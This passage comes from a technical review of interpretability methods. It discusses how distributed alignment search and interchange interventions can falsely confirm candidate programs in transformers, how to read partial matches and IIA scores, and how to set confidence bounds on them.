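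Makelov and colleagues argue that the feed-forward layers of real transformers provide many such directions. In GPT-2 small, each feed-forward layer has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream with 768 dimensions, so at least three quarters of the directions in its activation space cannot affect the output. They used DAS to look for the order of the names in feed-forward layer 8, which earlier work had found to contribute little to the task. The table gives the effect of swapping in activations from a sentence with the names in the opposite order. At 100% the model no longer prefers the correct name, and above 100% it prefers the other one.

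| What the swap replaced | Loss of preference for the correct name | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| the whole feed-forward layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| the direction DAS found in that layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| that direction, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| the whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| the direction DAS found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Makelov and colleagues found that replacing the whole layer had no useful effect, but replacing one direction within it removed nearly half of the model's preference. This mismatch is a warning sign, because if a layer carried a variable, replacing all of it should work about as well as replacing the part that holds the variable. Most of the direction's effect also vanished when they removed its disconnected part. In the residual stream, replacing the whole vector and replacing the single direction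 both worked, and they regard that direction as faithful. A tester who aligns `opp` with a direction can make the same comparison by also swapping the whole vector at that position.

In a 2024 reply, Wu and colleagues, who developed Boundless DAS, argue that using directions the output ignores is not a fault in itself, because a network may store a variable partly along such directions, according to the summary in *Parasite Features*. The copying network, for example, writes `x` to both `h1` and `h3`, so its activations vary along the direction halfway between these two. A swap along that direction gives (5, 0, 5) and an output of 5, and the output is still 5 if the tester leaves `h1` out. The direction therefore describes the network correctly even though its `h1` component doesn't affect the output.

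According to Méloux and colleagues, Wu and colleagues also argue that the direction DAS finds is useful because it lets researchers predict and control what the model does. This supports using DAS for control, but it is weaker support for using DAS to identify which program the network runs, because a swap can control the output through a route the network never uses.

Makelov and colleagues concede that the labels in their small example are arbitrary. Rotating its three hidden axes can make the misleading direction the one that carries the signal, while the other two become disconnected and dormant. They reply that rotating away the problem in a real transformer would mean mixing the activations of separate components, such as a feed-forward layer and the residual stream.

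### Parasite features

*Parasite Features* (Sutter et al.) shows that a swap can mislead even when it acts on two directions that the network uses. One direction separates the inputs in some way, and the other steers the output. If the alignment joins them, the swap reads from the first and writes to the second, although the network never connects the two.

The researchers illustrate this with a rule that no English speaker follows, under which a masculine subject takes a singular verb and a feminine subject takes a plural one ("the woman next to the counter are"). A language model represents the subject's gender because it needs it for pronouns, and it has a direction that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. For an alignment that tests one coordinate, a swap has the form

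`h' = h_b + (r · (h_s − h_b)) w`,

where `r` is the direction the swap reads and `w` the direction it writes. A rotation forces `r` and `w` to be the same unit vector. A general linear alignment lets them differ, as long as `r · w = 1`.

Suppose the activations have two coordinates, one for gender and one for verb number, and the verb is singular when the second is positive. "The man" is at (−1, 2) and "the woman" at (1, 2), so both get a singular verb. A linear alignment can read gender with `r = (1, 0)` and write it with `w = (1, −3)`. Swapping the gender value from "the woman" into "the man" then gives (1, −4), and the verb becomes plural. With a rotation, the same swap along the diagonal direction `(1, −1)/√2` gives (0, 1), and the verb stays singular. If the first coordinates were −3 and 3 instead, the rotation would give (0, −1) and a plural verb. A rotation can therefore also make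 a gender swap change the verb, but the two groups of inputs must be further apart. The researchers prove that this can happen with both kinds of alignment, under stricter conditions for rotations.

The experiments used a rotation followed by a linear map on just two of the coordinates. This slightly richer alignment made gender control the verb in Pythia-1B much more strongly than a rotation alone did. In Qwen2-1.5B, the best swap multiplied the odds of the intended verb form by about 17, compared with about 8 for a rotation alone. In GPT-2 medium, both alignments multiplied the odds by about 12, so a rotation alone was enough to fit a rule that the model doesn't follow.

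The researchers found the same pattern for the carry in two-digit addition, a variable that, unlike that rule, other researchers had seriously proposed. Suppose the base is 27 + 64, where the ones digits carry, and the source is 18 + 11, where they don't. Replacing the base's carry with the source's should change the answer from 91 to 81. Llama-3.1-8B adds such numbers with over 99% accuracy. A rotation could not align the carry with the model, but the richer alignment could.

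Two further tests suggest that the success was spurious. The researchers trained new alignments in which losing the carry changed the answer by some other amount, such as 3, which would turn 91 into 88. These alignments succeeded at least 96.6% of the time for every amount from 1 to 9, though no sensible addition program has a carry worth 3. The researchers also deleted the two dimensions the original alignment used, and accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Deleting random pairs left it at about 99.1%. As the researchers say, other parts of the model may have made up for the deletion, so this alone doesn't prove that the dimensions were unused. The model may also represent the carry in a nonlinear form that these alignments cannot capture.

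The reversing program could be vulnerable too. An untrained first layer already passes on some information about the string's length, because it averages the position encodings. An alignment could combine that signal with whichever direction sets the second head's reading position, and swapping `opp` would then succeed even if the network finds the length in another way.

### Ways to narrow the field

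The most common remedy is to allow only linear alignments. Sutter and colleagues recommend this when there is reason to think the network stores the variable linearly, and their results partly support it. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, linear alignment scores rose as the model learned to complete the names, while the most flexible alignments scored almost perfectly from the start. However, a linear alignment sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that the alignment had partly learned the task itself. Parasite features also pass when only linear alignments are allowed, and the XOR search found many rival explanations using only groups of neurons. The restriction therefore keeps the test from trivially passing every program, but more than one program can still pass.

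Testing on new inputs catches some bad alignments, depending on how much the inputs differ from the training data. Sutter and colleagues' alignments for untrained networks passed a test on held-out sentences. IIA was low when those sentences used names that had not appeared in training, so the alignments had learned something specific to the names. New vocabulary did not expose a parasite feature in another experiment, where the researchers trained an alignment on Llama-3.1-8B so that a sentence's topic, food or entertainment, would control whether the model called its sentiment positive or negative. The test sentences used entirely different nouns and adjectives, yet a swap still made the target label about 37 times more likely relative to the other. The direction for food works as well for "breakfast" as for "dinner", so new vocabulary doesn't break the false link between topic and sentiment.

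Untrained networks are a useful baseline for flexible alignments. If an alignment scores perfectly on random weights, a perfect score on trained weights adds no support for the candidate program. This baseline would probably miss many parasite features, because training creates some of the directions they exploit, but this is a guess, since the parasite experiments used only trained models. Sutter and colleagues compare choosing an alignment to the older, unsettled debate over how powerful a probe should be. Other researchers have already applied Hewitt and Liang's random-label control, originally used for probes, to causal interventions.

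A more direct control than the test with a carry of 3 is to fit the same kind of alignment to a program that is certainly false. For the reversing network, the tester could use a program that reads one position to the left of `opp` and train the alignment on the outputs it predicts after a swap. If the false program scores as well as the candidate, the candidate's score is not evidence that the candidate is right.

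Some of the competing programs may be compatible. A reversing program that finds the length in one step and another that uses three steps may both be true of the same network, because merging the three steps gives the shorter program. For this reason, Sun and Toneva, whose congruity score compares networks, define an interpretation relative to a chosen level of abstraction. Méloux and colleagues accept that explanations at different levels can coexist, but they fixed the level in their experiments, so differences in level don't explain their counts. They also point out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world differently but make identical predictions.

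This last reply is a philosophical position that no experiment can confirm in general, but a tester can check whether it applies to two particular programs. Both can be right if merging or dropping variables turns one program into the other. The averaging program and the program that reads the last index fail this check. They predict different outputs when the tester swaps a value that the first head reads, so at most one of them describes how the network finds the length.

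## What a partial match supports

A trained network often only partly fits a candidate program, and researchers have described such results loosely. Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, concluded that a version of BERT "at least partially embeds" an algorithm for how negation affects inference. In 2021, Geiger and colleagues found that another BERT model "partially realizes" a logic program, while a weaker network trained on the same data did not.

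A partial match can mean four different things, each of which supports a different claim. The network may match some of the program's components, match the program on some inputs, match a coarse version of the program but not a detailed one, or agree with the program on most but not all swaps.

### Some components match

In the reversing network of Weiss and colleagues, the second head matched `flip` but the first head did not match the uniform selector. A tester can put this result into the program by leaving the unmatched step open:

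```
opp     = unknown(tokens, indices)
flip    = select(indices, opp, ==)
reverse = aggregate(flip, tokens)
```

Swapping `opp` still tests this program. But the program makes no prediction about the first head, so the match on `flip` does not support the averaging program over the one that reads the last index.

Counting the matched components can also overstate the result, because a few wrong ones may barely change a test's score. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) describes a way to measure this on InterpBench networks, whose true circuits are known. The researchers take the ten largest circuits and replace between 5% and 75% of the components in each with the same number from outside the circuit. If a test scores the edited circuit almost as highly as the true one, a similar score on an ordinary network cannot show that every component is right.

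### A coarse version matches

Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, fine-tuned GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10. They used DAS to test seven programs on each of the model's 12 layers. Three programs carry one of the numbers forward, three add two of the numbers first, and one has a single variable for the whole sum.

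The program with only the whole sum had an IIA of 100% in every layer. Pîslar and colleagues call it the trivial model because it specifies no intermediate steps. It predicts only that the base run will give the source's answer, which happens whenever the swap carries over everything the answer depends on. The more detailed programs matched only partly in the middle layers. Among those that add two numbers first, the program starting with `x + y` did best, probably because a causal transformer can attend to `x` but not `z` when it processes `y`.

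A coarse match therefore supports the claim that the coarse variable passes through a certain place in the network, but not a claim about how the network computes it. It may not even distinguish one network from another. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) reports swaps on the task of completing a sentence with the right name for three cases: GPT-2 after training that concentrates its circuit, a comparison circuit without that training, and the unmodified model. Swapping the output variable gave nearly the same result in each case (0.995, 0.985 and 0.995, respectively). Swapping an intermediate variable, held by heads that suppress the repeated name, separated them better.

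A coarse variable can also be too vague to test. In *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, Xia and Bareinboim (2025) describe a data scientist who groups two insurance plans as "cheap". One plan has a 90% chance of paying a claim and the other has a 10% chance, so the effect of choosing a cheap plan is ambiguous. Existing definitions of abstraction rule out merging values with different downstream effects.

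The same problem would arise in the reversing program if a variable recorded only whether the string has more than three letters. Both "wxyz" and "vwxyz" count as long, but copying `opp` at position 0 from the first into "abcde" gives "d", while copying it from the second gives "e". Xia and Bareinboim solve this by letting the coarse value stand for a probability distribution over the detailed ones. If the two lengths were equally common, the program would predict "d" half the time. Merging the indicator, the average and the inverse into `length` avoids the problem because later steps use only the length.

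### What a high score can hide

*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, treats IIA as the degree to which a program describes a network, and one successful swap as "a piece of evidence" for the program. These readings can mislead when many of the swaps should leave the output unchanged, because a network unaffected by any swap gets all of those right.

Suppose a tester copies `opp` at position 0 from "xyz" into "abcde" and scores each output letter separately. The program predicts "cdcba". A network unaffected by the swap outputs "edcba", which matches four of the five letters, so it scores 80%.

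In general, let `q` be the share of cases where the output should change, `s` the success rate on those cases, and `t` the success rate on the others. Then

`IIA = q·s + (1 − q)·t`.

With `q` = 0.2, very different networks can have the same score:

| Success where the output should change | Success where it should not | IIA |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 80% |
| 50% | 100% | 90% |
| 100% | 87.5% | 90% |

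A score of 90% is therefore compatible with success on anything from half to all of the cases that matter.

The conjunction network has an IIA of 81.25%, but a network that ignored every swap would score 75%, because the program's output should change in only eight of the 32 swaps. The conjunction network is right on 22 of the 24 swaps that should not change the output, but on only four of the eight that should.

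The remedy is to report success rates separately for swaps that are predicted to change the output and swaps that are not. *Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning* (2024) describes experiments that use only pairs for which the predicted output differs from the original, and reports how often the model switches to the predicted answer. The other swaps still help check for side effects. In the reversing example, the last four letters should remain "dcba".

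The tester also has to state which cases a percentage covers. *When Does Correction Become Repair?* (2026), a paper on correcting language models' errors by changing their activations, identifies confusion over this as the largest source of misreading in such work. For one model, two reasonable ways of counting the same kind of error gave totals of 87 and 72. A method that fixed 36 errors would have a success rate of 41% by the first count and 50% by the second.

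Partial matches need particular care on inputs that the network gets wrong. On the price task, Wu and colleagues found a best IIA of 0.88 on inputs that Alpaca answered correctly and 0.71 on inputs it answered wrongly. They suggest that the model uses the same mechanism in both cases and narrowly misses the right answer when it is wrong. But some of the 0.71 may come from swaps that had no effect. The task has only two answers, so if the model is wrong on the base input and a swap doesn't change its answer, that answer matches the program's whenever the program predicts a change.

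### Finding the inputs that a program fits

An intermediate score may be an average over inputs where the program fits well and inputs where it fails. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, separate the two in four steps:

1. Keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly.
2. Find a candidate alignment, for example with DAS. If the score is near-perfect, the program may already be adequate, and if it is at chance, the alignment is probably uninformative. The remaining steps are for scores in between.
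3. Swap values between every pair of inputs in both directions, and link two inputs if both swaps match the program. Then search for a large group in which at least 98% of the pairs are linked, and put the remaining inputs in another group.
4. Train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to.

The first test was a logic task with a known formula. GPT-2 small, fine-tuned to read six tokens and answer whether `(o1 and o2) or o3` is true, reached 99.7% accuracy. Here `o1` and `o2` are each true when a certain pair of tokens differs, and `o3` is true when another pair is equal.

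Li and colleagues started with a program whose only variable was the final answer. DAS found this variable almost perfectly at the last position, but also found it with an IIA of about 0.78 at an earlier position in layer 7. The inputs there split into two groups according to whether `o4`, their name for `o1 and o2`, was true. When `o4` is false, the answer is `o3`, so a location that holds only `o3` appears to hold the answer.

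A short calculation supports this reading. If the location holds exactly `o3`, a swap fails only when the source's `o3` is false and the base and source have different values of `o4`. If each of the three conditions is true half the time, this happens in 0.5 × 0.375, or about 19%, of cases. The expected IIA is then 0.81, which is close to the reported 0.78, while a swap with no effect would score 0.53.

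They then added `o4` to the program and repeated the procedure. DAS found `o4` almost perfectly at a later position and less well at an earlier one, where the inputs split again, this time by `o1`. Starting from the answer alone, they recovered the steps of `(o1 and o2) or o3`. The formula `(o1 or o3) and (o2 or o3)` always gives the same answers but uses different intermediate values.

High scores within the group where `o4` is true are not evidence, though. The answer there is always true, so swaps should change nothing, and a swap with no effect would pass. The evidence comes from the group where `o4` is false and from the failures between the groups.

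The second test used Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, which read ten sentences such as "John fills a cup with beer" and then answered a question about one of them. The candidate program finds the sentence by its position in the list. Only 24% of pairs were linked. The program fitted when the question concerned one of the first three sentences or the last, and failed for the six in between. A classifier based on the sentence's position selected new inputs with an IIA of 90%, and one based on the model's internal features reached 98%. These scores are more informative because most swaps between different sentences should change the answer.

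Li and colleagues also searched Llama-3.1-8B for the variable that holds the language spoken in a city. They trained the alignment to change the language without changing other facts, such as the continent. Its overall IIA was 14.3%, but groups dominated by English-speaking and Spanish-speaking cities reached about 98%. They conclude that the alignment captures a few coarse language clusters. But swapping the language between two English-speaking cities should leave the answer at "English", so an alignment that did nothing would also succeed there. The result mainly shows that the alignment fails when the two cities' languages differ.

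Because the method chooses the group by its success, the group's high score is partly guaranteed. But random failures would not produce a large group. If 24% of pairs among 512 inputs were linked at random, the largest fully linked group would have about eight inputs. The classifier's success on new inputs is stronger evidence, because the tester predicts which inputs belong to the group before running the swaps. Li and colleagues note that their programs mostly have a single variable, and that errors in several interacting variables might leave no large group.

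### Several programs, each for some inputs

Pîslar and colleagues assign different inputs to different programs. A combined program might add `x` and `y` first when `x` is at most 3, and add `y` and `z` first when `x` is between 4 and 6. For larger values of `x`, it could use the trivial model.

The grouping procedure first runs swaps between all pairs of inputs for each program. It then builds a group for each program, starting with the inputs on which the program does best and adding more as long as the group's IIA stays above a chosen level. The program with the largest group keeps those inputs, and the procedure repeats on the rest. Any inputs left over go to the trivial model.

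This creates a trade-off between accuracy and coverage, the share of inputs that a program with internal steps explains. Assigning every input to the trivial model gives perfect accuracy but zero coverage, while assigning every input to one detailed program gives full coverage but usually lower accuracy. A combined program's score means little unless the tester reports both accuracy and coverage.

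They tested this on a logic task with 64 possible inputs, each with two truth values joined by "and" or "or", and possibly negated. At an IIA of 100% in layer 10, no single program covered more than about half of the inputs, while two of the combinations covered 75% and 88%. On the addition task, combined programs also covered more inputs than single programs did at accuracies of 90% and above.

Adding programs gives the search more ways to fit, so some increase in coverage is expected. The same swaps also both form the groups of inputs and score them, and the score leaves out swaps between groups. In Li and colleagues' logic task, swaps between groups failed, which revealed the missing variable. A combined program is more convincing if a simple rule, such as the size of `x`, predicts which program applies to an input, because a list of inputs could always be adjusted to fit the failures.

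### Confidence bounds on the score

Even a well-chosen score comes from a sample, and testers rarely fix the sample in advance. They check results as they arrive, stop when the score looks good, or look for more cases like a failure they have just seen. Asiaee gives confidence bounds that allow for this. With *n* swaps and an error probability `δ`, the basic bound on a score is the observed value plus or minus

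`√( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )`,

which is valid only if the tester fixed *n* beforehand. To allow checking and stopping at any time, he replaces `δ` with `6δ/(π²n²)`, which spreads the error probability over all possible stopping points.

For searches aimed at failures, the tester draws a share `α` of the swaps from wherever failures seem likely and the rest from the original distribution. Each result then gets a weight to undo the uneven sampling, and the bound grows by a factor of `1/(1 − α)`. Suppose a tester observes an IIA of 90% on 1,000 swaps, with `δ` = 0.05:

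| How the tester sampled | Margin | Range for the true IIA |
|---|---|---|
| number of swaps fixed beforehand | 4.3 points | 85.7–94.3% |
| free to stop at any time | 9.5 points | 80.5–99.5% |
| free to stop, with `α` = 0.3 aimed at likely failures | 13.6 points | 76.4–100% |

The fixed-sample margin is wider than the two points from the usual approximation because this bound uses only the number of swaps, but the bound holds for any sample size.

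The weights also affect the score. Suppose that 20% of the original swaps should change the output, and the tester aims all the extra draws, which are 30% of the total, at swaps of this kind. These swaps then make up 44% of the sample. If the network succeeds on half of them and on all of the others, its raw score is 78%. Weighting the swaps that should change the output by 0.2/0.44 and the others by 0.8/0.56 restores the score to 90%, its value on the original mix of swaps.

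The range in the last row includes 80%, the score of a network that ignores every swap. But such a network would have failed all 440 swaps that should change the output, while this one got 220 of them right. Ruling out such a network takes far fewer tests when those swaps are scored separately than when only the overall score is used.

Asiaee also uses a bound that tightens when the scores vary little. In one experiment on a handwritten-digit classifier, this bound needed 64 samples to show that a simplified network agreed with the original on at least 90% of swaps, compared with 1,141 for the simpler bound. Aiming the sampling at likely failures didn't help much. To certify a borderline score of about 92%, sampling that adapted to past failures needed a median of 3,800 samples, compared with 1,217 for ordinary sampling.

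The choice of swaps made a much larger difference than the choice of bound. One simplified network scored 99.0% when each hidden unit had a 10% chance of being swapped and 68.9% when the chance was 50%. A confidence interval applies only to the kind of swap the tester sampled. A tester who tries many locations or programs and reports the best one also needs a wider interval. For 20 candidates, dividing `δ` by 20 widens the fixed-sample margin from 4.3 to 5.8 points. Asiaee stresses that none of this shows whether the score measures the right thing.

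### How good a match has to be

One approach is a fixed cut-off, such as the 90% match accuracy that Huang and colleagues required of extracted programs. A cut-off is easy to state in advance, but the result can depend heavily on the value chosen. On Pîslar and colleagues' logic task, a cut-off of 80% IIA would have accepted every program, because each covered all 64 inputs at that level, while a cut-off of 100% would have rejected every program as a description of the whole task.

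Another approach is to test the candidate against named rivals on the same swaps. A rival can be another program, a deliberately false one, or a swap with no effect. Comparing the results swap by swap removes much of the noise. In one of Asiaee's comparisons, two simplified networks differed by 3.3 points. The simpler bound, with a margin of 6.7 points, could not separate them, but the tighter one, with a margin of 1.6 points, could. The winner may still be wrong if the right program was not among those tested.

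Accuracy also cannot distinguish rivals that all reach 100%. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) compares using directions found by DAS with copying the network's whole state. In 317 cases, both methods got every test pair right even though the learned direction had an inflated effect on the output probabilities. The tester also needs to compare effect sizes.

A third approach uses the program to predict the network's behaviour on new inputs, including longer ones. This test is the hardest to pass by accident because the tester makes the prediction before running the network. For example, a network that reverses five-letter strings with `opp = 4 - indices` should turn "abcd" into a default value followed by "dcb", while the full program would output "dcba". However, a network may fail on long strings for reasons unrelated to its program, such as position encodings it never saw in training. Such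 a failure limits the claim to shorter strings but doesn't refute it for them.

These approaches work best together. A cut-off is meaningful only when compared with the scores of rival programs and of swaps with no effect, and predictions on new inputs help show when a program was fitted to the test data.

| Partial match | Permissible claim | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| some components match | the network carries out the matched steps, and the others are unknown | write rival versions of the unmatched step and make swaps on which they disagree |
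| the program fits some inputs | the program describes the network on those inputs, if a rule identifies them in advance | predict the group of new inputs, then swap between groups to look for a missing variable |
| a coarse version fits but a finer one fails | the coarse variable passes through the tested place, by unknown steps | test other finer programs, and check that merged values have the same later effects |
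| IIA is high but below 100% | network and program agree on a stated share of a stated kind of swap, within a confidence interval | score the swaps that should change the output separately, look for a pattern in the failures, and run rivals on the same swaps |
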